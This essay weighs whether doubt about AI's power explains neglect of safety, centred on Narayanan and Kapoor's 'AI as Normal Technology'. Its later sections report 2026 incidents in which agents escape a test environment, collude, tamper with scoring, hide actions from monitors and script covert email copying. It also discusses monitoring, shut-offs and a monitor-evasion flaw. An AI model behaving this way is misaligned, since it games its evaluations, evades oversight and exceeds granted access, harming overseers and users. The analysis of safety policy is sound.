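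The November delay is the best example of people acting on their beliefs about AI without an incident to prompt them. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had helped to develop a new algorithm related to an important kind of encryption. But Amodei had already written that every company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. By "no incident" he meant that nothing new had gone wrong at Anthropic, which doesn't rule out the influence of the summer's events.

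OpenAI's restraint took computing power and time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Staff were expected to halt any suspicious activity they could not clear within 30 minutes. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards.

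Many employees also wanted someone to coordinate a slowdown. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that more than 1,300 people across every leading American AI company signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a certain level of capability. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes a reader of the letter who compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

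The signatures are good evidence that many people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believed AI was moving too fast and thought they couldn't fix this alone. Signing carried little risk because both companies publicly supported the letter, and people could sign and keep working on the next model, so the signatures do little to show that belief leads to sacrifice.

### A president who wanted to win

President Trump's reasons for rejecting Amodei's proposed slowdown were quite different from the doubts the White House had expressed in 2016. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins," which suggests that he expects the technology to be important.

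On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the agreement was voluntary, and the companies would police themselves through measures including internal controls and an outside auditor. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. The United States also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is more than the White House did about superintelligence in 2016, which fits the idea that governments act as AI improves. But the audits are voluntary and the government refuses to slow anything down, so it is giving up very little.

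Trump's beliefs are unclear. He had called warnings about AI a hoax, so he may have thought that AI was powerful but not dangerous. That would make him an outcome optimist as well as a racer. He didn't give a date for superintelligence, and signing an accord with the word in its title doesn't commit him to one. The administrations of 2016 and 2026 also differed in party, advisers and attitude to regulation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of no longer doubting superintelligence. But the comparison shows that a government can stop dismissing superintelligence and find another reason not to slow it down.

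Amodei partly shares the president's concern. He argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If each government expects the other to use a pause to get ahead, both can refuse to pause even if they believe every warning about AI.

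Slow institutions may also be part of the reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law will be too late for AI that arrives in two years, even if every member believes the forecast.

### Two doubters who acted

Stuart Russell chose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and wrote in *Human Compatible* that his own timeline of about eighty years was considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Yet he argued that preparation takes time, and in 2016 he founded a research centre at Berkeley to work on keeping AI under human control.

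He also found something to do. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three colleagues asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *u*, which the robot doesn't know but the person does. It has three options:

- acting at once, which is worth the average of *u*;
- switching itself off, which is worth 0;
- waiting for the person, who allows the action if *u* is positive and otherwise switches the robot off.

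If *u* is equally likely to be +10 or −6, acting is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 5, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. If it is certain that *u* is +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the person often makes mistakes, waiting can be worse than acting. The researchers didn't need advanced AI to work this out. It is much less clear whether the result helps with today's language models, which nobody designs this way. The paper is therefore better evidence against the claim that there was nothing to work on than against the claim that early work would not apply to later AI.

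Gary Marcus doubts AI's abilities more openly. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029, and in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. But in May 2023 he told the US Senate that the government should review AI systems for safety before companies release them widely, much as it reviews medicines. Earlier that spring, he had argued that AI doesn't have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. People can use unreliable systems to spread false information, or trust them with decisions the systems handle badly.

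For Marcus, then, AI's weaknesses are a reason for regulation. If he were persuaded that AGI was near, he would lose one argument for regulation and gain another. Arvind Narayanan is another doubter with proposals for handling AI's risks. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), he discusses his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress.

Russell worked on the danger that the doubt explanation is about, but his best guess of eighty years shows only moderate doubt. Marcus's doubt is about the near future, and the rules he wants are mainly for other dangers, although safety reviews before release would also cover very powerful models. Neither counterexample shows how someone would act if they thought, like Ng, that the danger might be hundreds of years away. Doubt that deep could still be enough by itself to stop someone working on superintelligence.

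### What defenders of the doubt explanation can say

People who expect powerful AI can still underestimate it. Forecasters who expected fast progress were often surprised by how fast it was, and Amodei became convinced of the need to slow down only after AI progress sped up in the summer of 2026. OpenAI seems to have underestimated what its agents could do to its own defences. While training was paused in September, it had agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outside evaluators separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.

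If these companies had known in 2025 what their models would do in 2026, they might well have built stronger defences sooner. That supports the claim that they neglected safety because they underestimated the next year's models, but it gives little support to the original claim that people neglected safety because they thought transformative AI was remote. Nobody predicts AI perfectly, so if every surprise counts as underestimation, then underestimation can explain any neglect.

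Believers also do more safety work than sceptics. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all employ safety researchers, and most firms that think of AI as ordinary software employ none. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution, published outside experts' grades for seven developers in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got C+, OpenAI C and DeepMind C−. Meta, whose chief AI scientist Yann LeCun was a leading sceptic, got D.

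But xAI also got a D, and the Chinese company DeepSeek got an F, although its founder had said that AGI might be two, five or ten years away. So the low grades went both to believers and to a company with a famous sceptic. Customers pay the companies that build the most powerful AI to make it reliable. Those companies also create more of the risk, so a developer with a hundred safety researchers may be neglecting safety more than a bank with none.

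Belief still made a difference for Bengio, and many of the people who built the field of AI safety did so because they expected powerful AI. The cases are consistent with belief making safety work more likely, and competition then determining how much of it a company will pay for.

### Choosing cases and counting them

A two-by-two table of belief in powerful AI and work on safety is easy to fill by choosing people who fit it. Founders and presidents leave a long public record of their views, but a researcher who expected AGI by 2030 and quietly kept improving image recognition does not. The leaders of AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate how powerful their products will be, so some apparent believers may have believed less than they told investors.

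A company doesn't have a single belief either, and someone could find evidence for putting OpenAI in a different cell. In August, just after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central team for assessing catastrophic risks, Altman said the company would act if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI denied the report, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* both for limits on superintelligence and for continuing to build smarter AI.

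A few counterexamples can refute the claim that doubt was strictly necessary or sufficient for neglect, but not the claim that it caused most of the neglect. Imagine 1,000 people who could work on safety, of whom 100 are believers and 900 are doubters. Suppose 40 of the believers and 90 of the doubters do safety work, so 870 people neglect it. If all the doubters became believers and behaved like the existing ones, 600 people would still neglect it, so removing doubt would end less than a third of the neglect.

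If 90 of the 100 believers worked on safety instead of 40, and nothing else changed, 820 people would neglect safety. Removing doubt would reduce that number to 100, so doubt would be the root cause by any reasonable standard. Both this case and the previous one include people like Legg and people like Russell, and the table would look the same for either.

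## The view of AI as normal technology

The most developed form of doubt today is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it. In their view, AI is a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

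Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said they were not AI sceptics and that the change might be on the scale of the industrial revolutions. So they accept that transformative AI is coming, but doubt that it will transform society within a few years or escape human control. If people with these doubts still want a lot of safety work, this kind of doubt isn't enough to cause neglect.

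### Why better AI may change little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from the applications companies build with them and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve suddenly, but applications and adoption each have their own limits on how fast they can advance.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. The health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own trials but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed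 antibiotics, so in the trials the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Applications that have to learn from the real world also take longer to develop. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, mastered chess in hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than twenty years because developers couldn't let the cars crash as they learned.

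Even in safer settings, many people try AI long before they rely on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Factories similarly took decades to benefit much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines.

Higher benchmark scores therefore don't refute the view. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had sent new readers to their essay, which they found strange because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough shouldn't turn readers away. Most of the forecasting errors from 2021 to 2025 concerned benchmarks, and those errors bear only on the first stage. The unexpectedly fast growth in AI companies' revenue is harder to reconcile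 with the view, because revenue is closer to adoption. But a firm can pay for AI to draft emails long before it trusts AI with anything dangerous.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared path to disaster into two steps. First AI becomes more capable and so gains power, and then people lose control of it. Many safety researchers think the first step is hard to prevent, so they try to make sure a powerful AI has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what a system can do, whatever its goals are.

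"AI as Normal Technology" proposes methods for controlling AI that mostly come from other kinds of engineering. A company can give an AI system only the access that a task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic shut-offs. A simpler and more reliable AI can supervise a more capable one. The paper argues against having a person approve every action, because that would be slow and the person would soon approve everything without looking. It predicts that companies will adopt these controls mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

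"AI as Normal Technology" gives a different reason for not relying on alignment to prevent misuse. Someone who plans to steal passwords can ask a model for a persuasive email without mentioning the theft. The model has no way to distinguish this request from ordinary marketing, so the defence has to come later, from email filters and secure browsers.

Narayanan and Kapoor address AI with bad goals of its own by imagining a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They argue that if it took the order too literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to run. This argument works well for a robot that misbehaves from the start, but less well for one that misbehaves only after people come to trust it, because they would trust it for having behaved well during trials.

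Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of deception an engineering problem. They expect better AI to help detect it and note that developers can look inside a model for signs of it. If they are right, their programme depends on the success of research on interpretability and deception, which is already a large part of AI safety researchers' work.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled the matter. This comparison supports doing more research, since astronomers responded to the 2% by making more observations. It is less reassuring if the answer might come too late,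 because people who have to decide before the measurements arrive still face a 2% risk, whatever kind of uncertainty lies behind it.

### The safety work they want

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, society's ability to keep working through a shock. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can have powerful AI.

| Area | What they favour | What they think is misdirected |
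|---|---|---|
| Research | Studies of how attackers actually use AI, and of defences outside the model | Concentrating on what models could do in principle |
| Misuse | Secure software, and checks on orders for synthetic biology | Relying on models to refuse, or removing every ability that someone could misuse |
| Control | Limited access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs | Leaving safety decisions to the model, or giving it more personal data so that it can judge its users |
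| Law | Transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Licences to build AI, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |

They see value in aligning models, which they say has reduced harmful and biased outputs and hinders casual attackers. They also want more funding for research on AI's risks, though they would spend it differently. They don't say how much society should spend, and they reject the kind of calculation Charles Jones used, because they think nobody has good grounds for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe. But even without estimating a probability, a government that decides against restricting AI is making a rough judgement that the danger doesn't justify the restrictions.

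Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of the White House's 2016 claim that the right near-term policies hardly depended on whether superintelligence was a danger. They sort resilience policies into four groups and say that three would help however AI develops. Policies in those three groups include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government and building early warning systems. The fourth group includes promoting open-weight models and giving defenders wide access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the policies in this group could make a superintelligence harder to control, so a mistake about AI's future would matter most for them. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

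Much of this programme wouldn't appear in a count of AI safety papers or staff. A hospital that updates its software becomes harder for an AI agent to attack, but its technicians wouldn't be counted as AI safety researchers. A country could therefore follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice closely and still appear to be neglecting safety. It would also be doing less to find out whether a very capable AI can be given the right goals, which would be real neglect if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about control.

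Kapoor and Narayanan defended the programme in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their argument about jobs but thought AI dangerous enough for the government to stop companies releasing some products. They replied that open-weight models are at most months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions provide little extra time. They also pointed out that for years software has been far better than unaided people at finding certain security flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of cyber defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

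They conceded, however, that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company. They also expected schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

A delay of a few months could still be valuable. Suppose hospitals need six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and attackers get a similar model after three months. The hospitals are then exposed for three months. Restrictions that delay the attackers by another three months would close the gap, but only if the hospitals spend that time fixing the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this argument, since they say testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

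### Critics and common ground

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the original essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thought Narayanan and Kapoor had paid too little attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world. Their answer is persuasive for medicine, where even a brilliant AI has to wait for the results of a drug trial, but less so for hacking, where an AI can test an attack on a computer in seconds.

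Alexander also questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events. He argued that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from tools more than biology, and that those tools include AI.

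That reply makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction harder to test. They had predicted that AI would struggle to beat trained people, especially teams with simple software. An AI's victory in the Metaculus Cup looks like evidence against this, but one tournament doesn't settle it. If the people may also use advanced AI, AI alone can win only when its human partners add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has already happened in chess, where a person working with AI can hardly do better than follow its advice.

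*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true, it doesn't bear on whether the essay's argument is sound.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worked with members of the *AI 2027* team on a statement of their shared views, which *Asterisk* magazine published in November 2025. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone developed "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency and wanted governments to be able to follow what AI companies were doing. They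 also thought it would be bad for a company to set off rapid self-improvement in secret.

The statement offers some support for the doubt explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably want different policies if they came to expect strong AGI soon, so their doubts affect which safety work they favour. But they agreed to a substantial list of precautions while still holding those doubts.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 lecture to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. He and Kapoor are less impressed than Dario Amodei by AI's help in building its successors. An August 2026 essay, which they list in *At a glance* among their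 most important work, concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor plan to turn their system for testing AI agents into an early warning of when AI can do transformative work. That would partly answer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about people who wait for a signal, because they would have specified the signal in advance. They have said less about what governments should do after such a warning.

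### The agents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have responded to new capabilities mostly by asking for better evidence. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out with three colleagues that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't released it, the code or the records of the run. They still accepted that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

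The break-in at Hugging Face that July was a harder case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that AI's risks arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks could not have prevented the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running hundreds of agents with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, even without customers. But if that counts as deployment, a developer can deploy dangerous AI as fast as it can build it, without the years of cautious trials that made deployment seem safe. "AI as Normal Technology" also expressed less concern about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it, and this attack happened during development.

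The incident fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on control better. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate and divided up the work. Some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for other ways to satisfy the test. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others explored ways to hide their actions. The obvious remedies are stricter limits on access and better monitoring, and Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended both.

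Kapoor and Narayanan had also written in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they acknowledged that control was not a solved problem. They called for more investment in control and for making companies liable, and presented their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Both statements can be true if good methods exist and companies fail to use them, but carelessness can't explain the previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents found that autumn.

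Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November 2026 Stuart Russell asked how people could keep power forever over machines far more powerful than themselves. He said that OpenAI had already lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people shouldn't give machines that much power. But the July agents took access that nobody had meant to give them, so this answer works only if people can enforce limits on that power.

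Days later, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a safety measure had produced a new kind of misbehaviour. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that developers shouldn't rely on training alone, but it also suggests that developers need to understand what training does to a model.

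### LeCun and the limits of language models

Yann LeCun doubts the capabilities of language models themselves. He has argued for years that they will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. One of his arguments is that they produce text one piece at a time, so mistakes accumulate. If each piece has an independent 1% chance of sending the answer wrong, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 pieces has almost no chance. But the mistakes aren't independent, because a model can correct its earlier errors. If mistakes accumulated as this calculation assumes, models could hardly complete the three-hour software tasks in METR's tests.

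LeCun's other main argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly two million bytes a second, the child's eyes have taken in about 100 trillion bytes, which is comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. Much of what the eyes see is repetitive, so the comparison may exaggerate how much a child learns by seeing. LeCun wants AI to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, then use that knowledge to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this idea.

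In May 2024, Jan Leike left OpenAI and warned that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that they first needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He was clearly using doubt about AI to dismiss the urgency of safety work, although his argument also included the belief that early work is useless.

LeCun's timeline was not very long, however. That October he said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which he said was close to Sam Altman's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI much later, in 2050. LeCun also thinks designers can build safety objectives into the systems he has in mind, and he puts the chance of disaster very low. He therefore seems to be unalarmed more because he is optimistic, and because he thought there was no design to work on, than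 because he thinks human-level AI is far off. Gary Marcus has similar doubts about language models but asked the Senate for safety reviews.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on language models and didn't need human-level intelligence to do it, though LeCun may be right about the limits of such models.

### Whether officials use the view to do less

A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell thought "AI as Normal Technology" could become a catchphrase among policy specialists, and expected people to misinterpret it. The reviewer also noted that the paper's argument is no reason to oppose laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

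Some writers have used the label to reassure people. The subtitle of Alberto's *How to Think of AI as a Normal Technology* told readers to stop worrying about the AI apocalypse. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* advised managers to handle AI with the methods they already use for other technology. It also discounted the dangers Anthropic had reported in its hacking model Mythos, because the evidence came from the developer's own experiments. That looks unwise after July 2026, when the OpenAI agents got loose in a developer's own experiment.

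These writers don't make policy, but Narayanan told Persuasion that he and Kapoor had long advised policymakers. His slides for a World Bank conference, published in *AI as Normal Technology*, included the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks. This doesn't show that the advice or the slides led any official to do less about safety. President Trump said he refused to slow AI down because America had to win, a reason that doesn't depend on AI being adopted slowly or being easy to control.

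The American government has also done little of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In May 2026 they complained that it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blamed a political system in which decisions are too easy to block and a president can restrict a few companies more easily than many agencies can work together. Even an official who agreed with them about AI would have had to persuade Congress to fund better security in schools and hospitals.
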